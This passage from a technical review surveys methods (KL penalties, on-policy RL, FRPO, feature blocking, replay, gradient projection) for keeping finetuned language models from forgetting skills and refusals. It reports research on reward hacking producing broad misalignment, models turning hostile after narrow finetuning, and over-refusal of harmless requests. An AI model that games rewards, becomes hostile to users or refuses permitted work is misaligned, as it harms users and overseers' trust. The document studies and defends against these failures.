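Φ_θ(x_i) is a list of the current network's activations on image x_i from several layers, and Φ_θ₀(x_i) is the same list for the original network. Matching only the last layer was not effective. All N images come from the finetuning set.

The researchers tested LDIFS mainly on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. After finetuning it on one dataset, they trained a simple linear classifier on the model's features for each of several other datasets and compared its accuracy with the original model's. Finetuning on satellite images lowered average accuracy on the other datasets by 3.75 points. With an L2 penalty on the weights, accuracy fell by 0.85 points, and with LDIFS it rose by 1.32 points. Finetuning on photographs of house numbers lowered accuracy by 8.73 points, compared with 2.11 with the L2 penalty and 0.29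 with LDIFS. In both cases, LDIFS lowered accuracy on the new task by less than a point.

Mukhoti and colleagues computed the penalty only on satellite images, yet the finetuned model's features also stayed close to the original model's on images of everyday objects and traffic signs. This is evidence against the worry about inputs, and they conclude that images from the finetuning set can be enough to preserve the features.

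The test is lenient, however, because it trains a new classifier each time. It measures whether the features still contain the information, not whether the model still acts on it. A finetuned chat model could represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests and still comply with both, and this test would not detect the loss of refusals.

### A KL penalty toward the original model

For language models, the most common output penalty is the KL divergence from the original model. Let π₀(·|x) be the original model's distribution over answers to prompt x, and π(·|x) the current one. In supervised finetuning, a developer can minimize

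L_new + β · average over x of KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x)).

In reinforcement learning, the developer usually maximizes the average of r(x, y) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)), where r is the reward for the answer y that the model itself generates to a prompt x from the new task.

The two formulas put the models in opposite orders, so they penalize the same change differently. If the original model refused a request 99% of the time and the finetuned model refuses it half the time, the divergence is 0.64 nats in the first order and 1.61 in the second. The second is larger because it penalizes the finetuned model more for giving answers that the original almost never gave.

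For small weight changes Δθ, either version of the KL penalty is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher matrix. Elastic weight consolidation approximates the same expression, but the KL penalty uses all of F, including interactions between weights, without anyone having to compute it. Elastic weight consolidation measures F on old data, whereas in the KL penalty F depends on the prompts used. With new-task prompts, the penalty protects the directions that matter for the new task. A direction that affects only refusals has no curvature on those prompts, so the penalty does not resist movement along it. A developer can avoid this by adding other prompts to the penalty, which makes the method similar to replay.

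### Does divergence on the new task predict forgetting?

There is nevertheless evidence that divergence on new-task prompts is a good predictor of how a model changes on old tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) finetuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also finetuned OpenVLA-7B, which controls robots, to pick up a can in simulation. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings, using either SFT or reinforcement learning on the same prompts.

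The reinforcement learning used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Each answer scored 1 for success or 0 for failure, and there was no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language models on six benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

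Models trained with reinforcement learning improved on the new task while their scores on the old benchmarks stayed almost unchanged. Models trained with supervised finetuning (SFT) reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost old abilities. The difference was largest in math, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop on the old benchmarks.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues used a three-layer network that they could train to completion many times. They pretrained it on two tasks, recognizing clothes and telling even from odd digits, then finetuned it only on the digits. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer, so many output distributions would score 100%. SFT used labels drawn from one of these distributions, chosen arbitrarily, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer.

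They then looked for a measurement that would predict how much the network forgot about clothes. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounts for.

| Change from the original network | R² |
| --- | --- |
| KL(π₀ ‖ π) on new-task inputs | 0.96 |
| KL(π ‖ π₀) on new-task inputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs on new-task inputs | 0.80 |
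| Distance between weights, scaled by old-task Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Distance between activations (L2) | 0.55 |
| Distance between weights (L1) | 0.34 |

SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL divergence, so once the divergence was known, knowing the training method added little to the prediction of forgetting. The distance that elastic weight consolidation penalizes predicted forgetting much less well, even though it used old-task inputs. In the language models, KL(π₀ ‖ π) predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71.

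The researchers also manipulated divergence directly to test whether it causes forgetting or is only correlated with it. In the digit task, they could calculate which of the labels that scored 100% were closest in KL divergence to the original network's predictions. A network finetuned on these "oracle" labels with ordinary SFT forgot less than the networks trained with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from the distribution it reaches rather than from the algorithm. But they ran this test only on the toy task, because nobody can calculate the closest correct distribution for a language model's answers.

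Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why divergence on the new task should disrupt old knowledge. A linear model suggests part of the answer. Suppose the output is w · x, and training on a new input x moves the weights along x until the output has changed by d. The output on an old input z then changes by d(x · z)/(x · x). For any fixed pair of inputs, the two changes are proportional, with a ratio that depends on how much the inputs overlap. If something similar holds in large networks, divergence should be a good way to compare training runs on the same data, but the same amount of divergence could be harmless for one dataset and damaging for another.

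None of the six benchmarks asked the language models to refuse anything, so the study does not tell us how refusals would have fared.

### What on-policy data contributes

On-policy data is text that the model generates during training. It tends to keep divergence small because training can only reinforce answers the model already gives.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in wording A 30% of the time and in wording B 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 60%. Discarding the wrong answers and keeping the proportions of the rest gives 75% A and 25% B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that among all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest divergence from the original model, KL(π ‖ π₀), which here is 0.92 nats. If a dataset uses only wording B, SFT on it pushes the model toward a divergence of 2.30 nats with no gain in accuracy over the 75/25 mix. They also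 prove, under idealized conditions, that reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward converges to the closest fully successful policy the model can represent.

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which might have explained why it forgets less. To check, the researchers trained models on the chemistry questions with two more methods. One reinforced the model's own correct answers and ignored the wrong ones, and it forgot as little as GRPO. The other used both correct and incorrect answers from outside sources, and it behaved like SFT. The reduced forgetting therefore came from training on on-policy data.

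Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with more models and included safety in their measure of forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. A larger Llama model generated the answers used for SFT. The table shows the points gained on the task being trained, then the average points lost across the two tasks not being trained, a math benchmark and two safety benchmarks.

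| Model and method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO caused almost no forgetting, except for Llama on instruction following. An average close to zero could still include a loss on safety offset by gains elsewhere.

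These GRPO runs included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference, again except for Llama models on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare each answer with the group's average, also forgot little, although they usually learned less.

Forgetting also depends on how recently the training answers were generated. Chen and colleagues generated answers from the original model once, kept the correct ones, and trained on them for two epochs (passes through the data). This caused severe forgetting, even though by the argument about wordings A and B it should aim at the closest correct distribution. This is probably because five sampled answers per prompt represent the whole distribution poorly, so repeated training pulls the model toward those particular texts. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting to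 mild or none, and is more efficient than generating them at every step. For customers who would otherwise use SFT, this may be the most practical result in the study, if they can check which answers are correct.

### Why mode-seeking training can forget less

One standard argument is that reinforcement learning should forget more than SFT. SFT minimizes the divergence KL(target ‖ model), which is large when the target distribution contains answers the model rarely gives, so the model spreads out to cover every mode (a peak in the distribution, such as a cluster of similar answers). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(model ‖ target), which is large when the model gives answers the target rarely contains. A model can keep this divergence low by concentrating on one mode, so we might expect it to lose old behavior as it learns new behavior.

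Chen and colleagues simulated both cases with bell curves. The target had an old mode at −3 and a smaller new mode at 3.5. They measured forgetting as the overlap lost with the old mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, once overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9. When the model was a single bell curve that started near the old mode, the standard argument held, and the SFT version lost 0.64 while the reinforcement learning version lost 0.70.

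They then gave the model two bell curves, one near the old mode and a smaller one at 0.5. This time the SFT version lost 0.12, while the reinforcement learning version kept the old mode largely intact. The SFT examples all came from the new mode, and the model raised its probability there partly by taking probability away from the old one. The reinforcement learning examples came from the model itself, and training moved the smaller curve to the target without disturbing the other curve.

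A chat model presumably has many modes, so the second case is more realistic. But it still depends on the model having a mode close enough to the new behavior. When the smaller curve was further from the target, the reinforcement learning version began to forget too.

They also checked the claim from *RL's Razor* on their own runs. GRPO had both lower divergence and less forgetting than SFT, as expected, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting across all models, methods and tasks was only 0.52. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, one round of self-generated SFT on general knowledge gave a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while GRPO on arithmetic gave a divergence of 34.9 and a loss of 0.9. We would expect this from the linear model, since the tasks differ. A developer could use divergence to choose between runs on one customer's data, but a single divergence limit may not be safe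 for every customer.

### Training a model to withstand later finetuning

All of these methods depend on whoever does the finetuning, and a customer may not use them. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead change the developer's own reinforcement learning. Their method, FRPO, looks for a model that would still earn a high reward after the worst finetuning within a given distance. For the developer's model π and a finetuned version Q, it solves

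max over π of [ min over Q of the average reward of Q ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and Q can be any model whose average divergence KL(Q ‖ π) is at most ρ.

Searching over every possible Q would be impractical, but the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst Q multiplies the probability of each answer y by e^(−r(y)/λ), which favors low-reward answers, and rescales the result. A smaller λ corresponds to a larger distance ρ. Substituting this solution turns the first term into

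−λ log( average over the model's answers of e^(−r/λ) ).

When λ is very large, this score is just the average reward. When λ is smaller, occasional bad answers lower the score more. Suppose one model gets a reward of 0.8 on every answer, while another gets 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest. The second model has the higher average reward, 0.9, but with λ = 0.2 it scores only 0.45, while the first scores 0.80. The second scores lower because finetuning could easily amplify the bad answers it already gives.

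Sabbaghi and colleagues used either FRPO or GRPO to train Mistral and Qwen chat models on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, which were included to avoid over-refusal. They then finetuned the models on Alpaca or grade-school math. The FRPO models kept more of their refusals than the GRPO models. For Mistral, this advantage held across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate, training length and finetuning method. Both groups learned the math about equally well (56.2% for FRPO and 55.5% for GRPO), so FRPO had not simply made the models harder to train.

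A test on skills gave similar results. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with GRPO and FRPO both scored 73.0% on math problems. After finetuning on code, math scores fell to 42.3% for the GRPO version and 64.5% for the best FRPO version, while their coding scores were nearly identical. The benefit was largest at λ = 2, fell at 0.5 and rose again at 0.2.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reduced forgetting by seeking flat minima in weight space. Sabbaghi and colleagues tried a related method, sharpness-aware minimization, and found that it preserved safety better than plain GRPO but less well than FRPO. They argue that limiting the size of weight changes allows many changes that no finetuning would make, while limiting KL divergence constrains the outputs directly.

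FRPO also avoids the problem of inputs, because it measures both reward and divergence on the developer's own prompts, including the harmful ones. But it protects only the behavior that the reward measures, and it depends on bad answers appearing during training. If a model complies with some kind of harmful request once in a thousand tries, a group of 4 to 16 sampled answers will almost never include one that complies, and the formula then has nothing to penalize.

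### Little forgetting does not mean unchanged values

On-policy training keeps a model close to the original, but how close depends on the reward. In 2025, research by Anthropic and OpenAI on reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developer intended) found that reinforcement learning can itself produce broad misalignment when the rewards are flawed. For example, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model became broadly misaligned even though it was learning from its own answers.

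This does not contradict the proof in *RL's Razor* that training selects the closest policy among those that earn full reward. If full reward requires bad health advice, every policy in that set gives bad health advice. The proof also does not cover prompts outside the training set. Two models could give identical answers to every health question, and so have the same divergence on the new task, while only one of them is hostile on other topics.

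Measuring divergence on ordinary conversations would help, but a change in values may produce only a small divergence. Suppose a model gives a hostile answer in one of every thousand conversations before training and one of every twenty afterwards. Considering only whether each answer is hostile, the divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π) is about 0.05 nats. The GRPO runs that Chen and colleagues measured diverged by 0.4 to 71 on their new tasks, with almost no forgetting. A limit loose enough to allow useful learning could therefore also allow a fiftyfold rise in hostile answers.

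Benchmarks of old abilities may not reveal the change either. Domingues and colleagues found that models whose misalignment had risen substantially mostly kept their capabilities. Low forgetting scores are evidence that a model has kept its skills, so a developer who wants to know about its values has to test those separately.

### Constraining selected internal features

A developer worried about a particular change in character could try to block that change and leave everything else free to change. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built on the finding by Wang and colleagues that a few internal features control emergent misalignment. They first finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on incorrect financial advice to produce a misaligned model. They then used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of 32 to look for the features whose activity differed most between the original and misaligned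 models on 44 test prompts. They kept the 20 features that could make the original model misaligned when steered one way (strengthened or weakened) and could make the misaligned model behave better when steered the opposite way.

They then finetuned the original model again with an added penalty. For a feature k that rises with misalignment, the penalty on each token is

max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)²,

where z_k is the feature's activity in the current model and z_k⁰ its activity in the original model on the same text. For features that fall with misalignment, the two terms change places. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction. Like Learning without Forgetting and LDIFS, the method computes its penalty on the finetuning data, in this case on the tokens of the answers.

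The task was deliberately difficult because the model had to learn to give bad financial advice without becoming harmful elsewhere. After one epoch of ordinary finetuning, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of the separate evaluation prompts. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong penalty reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers above the penalized one reduced misalignment to 3% with almost no added incoherence.

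Penalizing the features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment from other training data. Averaged over six kinds of harmful data, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, while success on the intended task fell by about 4%. Penalizing randomly chosen features did not have this effect. This is strong evidence that different harmful datasets cause misalignment partly through the same features, and that a model can learn the narrow behavior without them.

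The protection did not last through longer training. After two epochs with a fairly strong penalty, about 32% of answers were misaligned again, even though the penalty had stayed near zero throughout. Misalignment returned even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer above layer 20, so the model did not need to adapt those layers. When they replaced the model's layer-20 activity with the original model's at each generated token, misalignment fell to zero, so the cause was already present by that layer. A new search found layer-20 features that could still steer the model's behavior, though less strongly than the first set. They conclude that the model was using other features to produce the same behavior. Penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower during long training.

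That explanation is plausible, and it resembles what happened when other researchers froze safety-critical neurons and finetuning appeared to bypass them. But the near-zero penalty is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the penalty is computed only on financial answers. It shows that the blocked features stayed largely inactive on those answers, but they could have become active again on the evaluation prompts, where the misalignment appeared, without increasing the penalty.

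## Does replaying old training data preserve behavior?

Replay, also called rehearsal, mixes old examples into the new training data, so it can counter changes that a penalty computed only on new-task prompts would miss. Replaying all the old data should largely prevent interference, since McCloskey and Cohen's network learned both word lists when it trained on them together. But someone finetuning a chat model usually has only a small sample of the old data, or a substitute for it. They also have to decide what the model should learn from each replayed example.

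### Rehearsal in memory research

Damage to the hippocampus and nearby regions destroys recent memories but spares old ones, and in severe cases the loss reaches back 15 years or more. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) explains this by proposing that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly. It then reactivates them in the neocortex, interleaved with other experiences, and the neocortex changes a little each time. *Considerations arising from a complementary learning systems perspective on hippocampus and neocortex* (McClelland and Goddard) describes this as the hippocampus "replaying" episodes.

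McClelland and colleagues repeated a simulation by David Rumelhart to show what slow, interleaved learning can do. A small network learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. After 500 passes through the interleaved facts, it represented similar things in similar ways. If such a network then learns that a sparrow is a bird while still training on the old facts, it also correctly answers what sparrows can do, without having been trained on those answers.

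Replay in the brain is only loosely analogous to replay in machine learning. The hippocampus replays new experiences to a system that holds old knowledge, while a developer replays old examples to a model learning something new. But in both cases, learning combines old and new material.

In 1995, Robins proposed pseudo-rehearsal, a version of replay for cases where the old examples are gone. Before the new training starts, the researcher feeds random inputs to the network, records its outputs, and adds these pairs to the new training data in place of the old examples. The pairs are a sample of how the network behaves, so training on them helps preserve that behavior, even though the network was never taught those particular answers. Random strings would be poor inputs for a chat model because they look nothing like conversation, but the original model can generate its own text to replay.

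### How much old data is enough

If a fraction p of the training examples comes from the old data, training minimizes

L_mix = (1 − p) L_new + p L_old.

The first term teaches the new task, and the second raises the total loss whenever the model gets worse at the old one.

The two-weight example suggests why a small p can be enough. With p = 1%, training ends near (0.01, 0.99), where the new loss is practically zero and the old loss is 0.05, compared with 1.26 without replay. Many settings of the weights fit the new task perfectly, so even a weak signal from the old data can determine which one training reaches. But a weak signal takes longer to have an effect. In this example, the model fits the new task about 40 times as fast as it moves toward the solution that also keeps the old loss low, so a short training run would benefit little from replay.

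Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much pretraining text a language model needs to replay. They pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then finetuned all the weights on text from one of 12 domains, such as emails, legal documents or math problems. They varied the amount of finetuning text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of pretraining text mixed in from zero to 5%. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text at the point where the model did best on unseen text from the new domain.

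Replaying 1% prevented most of the forgetting and barely affected how well the models learned the new domain. In one run, 1% came to about 600,000 tokens, out of the billions the model had seen in pretraining. When there was little finetuning text, replay sometimes improved results on the new domain by reducing overfitting.

Across 1,500 finetuning runs, this formula predicted the loss on pretraining text with an average error of about 0.5%:

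rise in old loss = A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E.

D is the number of finetuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each domain. More finetuning text causes more forgetting, and a larger model forgets less. Replaying a share p has the same effect as making the model 1 + Bp times larger. For math problems, B is about 9,100, so 1% replay is equivalent to a model 92 times larger and divides the first term by about 28. For Wikipedia, B is only 287, and the same 1% divides the term by about two. Wikipedia is more similar to the pretraining text, so replay had less forgetting to prevent.

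The replayed text also has to be varied. In a test with the smallest model, Bethune and colleagues limited the supply of pretraining text to as little as 32,000 tokens. This was enough for short finetuning runs, but long ones repeated the same tokens so often that the model overfitted to them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

These results don't show that replaying 1% of old data is enough to preserve safety. Replaying ordinary web text gives a model little or no practice at refusing. Replaying refusals is more relevant, but when Qi and colleagues mixed 500 of them into Alpaca, about 1% of the data, this only partly prevented the damage to safety.

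### Storing the old model's scores

A stored label tells a network only which answer was right. The old network's output scores also show how plausible it found the alternatives, for example that a particular handwritten 2 looks rather like a 3. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, used this extra information in a method called Dark Experience Replay (DER). For each stored example, it keeps the network's logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. A variant called DER++ also keeps the correct answer. The full loss is

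L_new + α · average of ‖z − h_θ(x)‖² + β · average of ℓ(y, x),

where x is a stored example, z its stored logits, h_θ(x) the current model's logits, y the correct answer and ℓ the ordinary training loss on that answer. The α term teaches the model to reproduce its earlier scores for every possible output, and the β term teaches it to give the stored answer. Setting α to zero gives ordinary replay, and setting β to zero gives DER.

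Learning without Forgetting also matches old outputs, but on the new task's inputs. Buzzega and colleagues compared the two approaches on a network that learned to recognize ten kinds of object, two at a time. The table shows the network's final accuracy on all ten, with memory for either 200 or 5,120 examples.

| Method | 200 examples | 5,120 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary replay | 44.8% | 82.5% |
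| DER | 61.9% | 83.8% |
| DER++ | 64.9% | 85.2% |

Without protection, accuracy was 19.6%, about what a network would get if it recognized only the last two kinds. Learning without Forgetting and a version of elastic weight consolidation did no better. Training on all the kinds together gave 92.2%. The stored scores helped most when memory was small, but with 5,120 examples in memory they added little to ordinary replay.

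### Replaying refusals during three rounds of finetuning

Alssum and colleagues had found that DER reduces harmful compliance after finetuning on a single task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated the effects of the two replay terms over a longer sequence. They finetuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models on code generation, German-language summarization and science questions, in all six orders, with 5,000 examples per task. They trained a new LoRA adapter for each task and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

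With replay, the training data for every task included the same 500 examples from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looked harmful with a helpful answer. The researchers kept only harmful requests that the original model already refused and harmless ones that it already answered.

Finetuning without replay made both models less safe in every task order. Averaged over the six orders, the ASR rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Task order made a large difference. Llama's ASR was 10.4% after training only on the science questions, but averaged 47.7% when they came last. A developer who tests each task separately could therefore badly underestimate the risk of a sequence.

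The next table compares the replay methods' results, averaged over three of the orders. The researchers measured attack success rate (ASR) on 240 harmful requests and over-refusal on 500 harmless ones.

| Training | Mistral ASR | Mistral over-refusal | Llama ASR | Llama over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
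| Replay of supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the original's scores (DER) | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both (DER++) | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Replaying the supplied answers made Mistral far safer than before finetuning, but the model also refused two thirds of the harmless requests. Matching the original model's scores kept both its safety and its refusals of harmless requests fairly close to where they had started. Llama already refused so many of the harmless requests in this test that its rate had little room to rise. On an easier set of harmless prompts, replaying supplied answers raised Llama's refusal rate from 4.8% to 24.9%, while matching scores left it at 4.5%.

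All of these models learned the new tasks about equally well. Mistral's average score on code, for instance, was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. Task scores therefore don't show whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

The differences are too large for chance or training details to explain. Replay changes how the examples are batched and adds training steps, but a control with the same changes and no replay loss shifted the average ASR by at most 3.3 points. The contrast between the two methods also appeared with three random seeds in one task order, and in a test of Gemma-2-9B with a single task order. But the study relied on automated judges and used only direct harmful requests, so it does not show how well the finetuned models would resist a determined attacker.

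### Why the two kinds of replay have different effects

The models changed a lot when trained on the supplied refusals, even though the original models already refused those prompts. The one-weight model used earlier helps explain why. It refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is its refusal score. When it trains on a supplied refusal, the loss is −log p, which has slope −(1 − p). This slope is never zero, so each step raises w, however reliably the model already refuses. The score-matching loss, (w − w₀)², has zero slope at the original score w₀, so it has no effect until finetuning moves the score, and then it pulls the score back.

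Suppose the original model refuses one harmful request 90% of the time, another 50% of the time, and a harmless request that looks harmful 10% of the time. If replay contains only the first request, and training on it raises the refusal score by 3 for all three, the rates become 99%, 95% and 69%. The model becomes much safer on a harmful request that wasn't in the replay data, and much less useful on the harmless one. In Mistral, the 150 helpful answers in the replay data were clearly not enough to counteract this.

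Score matching instead pulls the three rates back toward 90%, 50% and 10%, so it preserves the original model's faults along with its strengths. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones. Finetuning without replay had reduced Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests to 11.1%, so preventing forgetting also prevented a change that many customers would welcome.

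For Mistral, combining the two losses gave results between those of each loss alone, but much closer to those from supplied answers than to those from score matching. Changing the mix of examples also helped. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests with the combined loss, over-refusal fell by 11 and 15 points in two task orders, while the ASR rose by 5.5 and 1.2 points.

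### The refusal direction was a poor guide to safety

Earlier research found that many chat models have a "refusal direction", the difference between their average internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. Removing this direction from a model's activity can nearly eliminate refusals. However, an unchanged refusal direction may not mean that a finetuned model is safe.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the cosine similarity between each finetuned model's refusal direction and the original model's, where 1 means the two point the same way. These are the averages for Mistral.

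| Training | Similarity to original direction | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No replay | 0.737 | 69.6% |
| Replay of supplied answers | 0.718 | 1.0% |
| Matching the original's scores (DER) | 0.976 | 46.7% |
| Both (DER++) | 0.960 | 7.1% |

The direction had rotated by almost the same amount in the least safe model and the safest one. Preserving the direction unsurprisingly failed to make Mistral safe, since the original model complied with half of the harmful requests. But a similar direction was not a reliable sign of unchanged behavior either. The last two models had directions almost equally similar to the original's, yet one complied with more than six times as many harmful requests as the other.

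In Llama, refusals after replay of supplied answers also seemed to depend much less on this direction. Removing the finetuned model's own refusal direction eliminated only 6% of its refusals, compared with 71% after score matching. Refusal may have spread over several directions, or it may depend on a different direction that the measurement missed. The researchers looked for the direction in only one layer per model and tested its removal on 60 prompts, so they could not tell which explanation was correct.

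Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried SafeLoRA, which changes the weight updates after finetuning and uses no replay. In Llama, it reduced the average ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% and raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. Both figures are roughly halfway back to the original model's, so SafeLoRA seems to have partly restored the old behavior, including the over-refusal. At the same setting, it slightly raised Mistral's ASR, to 72.4%. A stronger setting brought Mistral back to about its original level in the one task order tested. They did not tune SafeLoRA for each model or check how well the models still performed the new tasks, so this is not a fair comparison with replay.

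### What to replay when the old data is unknown

The Mistral and Llama results suggest that customers don't need the developer's own safety data, because a public dataset worked well in its place. The benefits also extended to three other collections of harmful requests, where Mistral's ASR fell from between 36% and 43% before finetuning to at most 2% after finetuning with supplied answers. But all of these tests used direct requests in English, so a model that does well on them could still fail on other kinds of requests.

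If the original model behaves well, matching its scores is safer than supplying new answers, and works on any prompt without anyone having to write a good answer. Otherwise, the developer has to supply better answers. But training on supplied answers is itself a kind of narrow finetuning and can generalize too far, as it did when it sharply increased Mistral's over-refusal.

A general disposition, such as not being hostile to users, is harder to replay than refusals because no obvious set of prompts covers it. A developer would need to replay a wide range of ordinary conversations to prevent emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues tested interleaving ordinary examples with the harmful data, and a later section compares this method with others.

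Matching logits may have an advantage here because it can detect changes in very unlikely outputs. Suppose finetuning raises the probability of a hostile word from one in a million to one in a thousand. The KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.001 nats, but the word's logit rises by about 6.9, which gives a squared error of 48. Much of this advantage may disappear in practice, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado average the squared error over the whole vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, the same change adds only about 0.0015 to the loss at that position. They did not test for hostility or other signs of emergent misalignment.

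### Leaving out the most damaging new examples

A customer with no suitable replay data can instead choose which new examples to train on. Bach and colleagues, who found that examples with large gradients do the most damage to safety, turned this into a training method in April 2026. For each batch, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the loss on every example and discard those more than one standard deviation from the batch average, which leaves about 68%.
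2. Compute the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train on the examples whose gradients are closest to the median, up to a fifth of the original batch.

Each of three chat models was finetuned on general instructions, then math, then medical questions, then reading comprehension. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the training stages. The last row is for a variant that chose the examples with the smallest gradients.

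| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Choosing examples with gradients near the median reduced the attack success rate by more than half in every model. Compared with ordinary finetuning, average scores on the new tasks were about the same for LLaMA and higher for the two Qwen models. Choosing the smallest gradients was safer still, but task scores were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with gradients near the median.

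Part of the benefit may come from training on less data, since random selection also helped and accounted for nearly half of the improvement in LLaMA and Qwen3. The closest competitor was O-LoRA, which keeps each task's LoRA update perpendicular to the earlier ones. Its attack success rates were 16.5%, 23.3% and 6.8% on the three models.

The method requires about 51% more computation. Bach and colleagues did not report over-refusal, so some of the safer models may simply have refused more often. The most damaging examples tended to have very short answers, so the method probably works best on varied data, where it can choose examples with longer answers. If a customer wants one-word labels for every input, all the examples will have short answers, and selection may help less.

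## Does removing conflicting gradient directions preserve behavior?

Selecting examples by gradient size, as Bach and colleagues did, discards most of the data. Gradient projection keeps every example and removes only the part of each update that points along directions an earlier task depends on. If g is the new task's gradient and v is a direction to protect, the corrected gradient is

g̃ = g − ((g · v) / (v · v)) v.

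The subtracted term is the part of g that lies along v, so g̃ is perpendicular to v. If v is the gradient of some quantity, a small step along g̃ barely changes that quantity. The methods differ mainly in what they use as v and how often they recompute it.

### Correcting only the steps that conflict

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduces GEM, a method that keeps some examples from each earlier task. At every step, GEM computes the gradient of each old task's loss on its stored examples and takes the inner product with the new task's gradient. If no inner product is negative, GEM uses the new gradient unchanged, so old tasks can still improve. Otherwise, it replaces the new gradient with the nearest vector that has no negative inner product with any old gradient. The method relies on steps small enough for the losses to be roughly linear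 and on stored examples that represent the old tasks well.

GEM reached an average accuracy of 86% on 20 tasks of recognizing digits rotated by different angles, with one pass through the data, compared with 53% for plain training and 55% for elastic weight consolidation. With five passes per task, plain training fell to 43% while GEM rose to 89%, matching a network trained on all the tasks shuffled together. Memory size mattered more on a benchmark of 100 kinds of object, where GEM's accuracy rose from 49% with 200 stored examples to 65% with 5,120.

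GEM is slow because it needs a gradient for every old task at every step. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) replaces these with one average gradient, computed on a random batch of stored examples from all the old tasks. If the new gradient conflicts with the average, A-GEM applies the formula above with the average as v.

A-GEM's tradeoff is weaker protection for individual tasks. Suppose a step would raise the loss on malware refusals by 1 and lower the loss on fraud refusals by 2. GEM would correct the step if it treated the two as separate tasks, but A-GEM would leave it unchanged because the average loss would fall. This could matter for safety because refusals weaken unevenly across categories. A later section compares A-GEM with other methods on safety.

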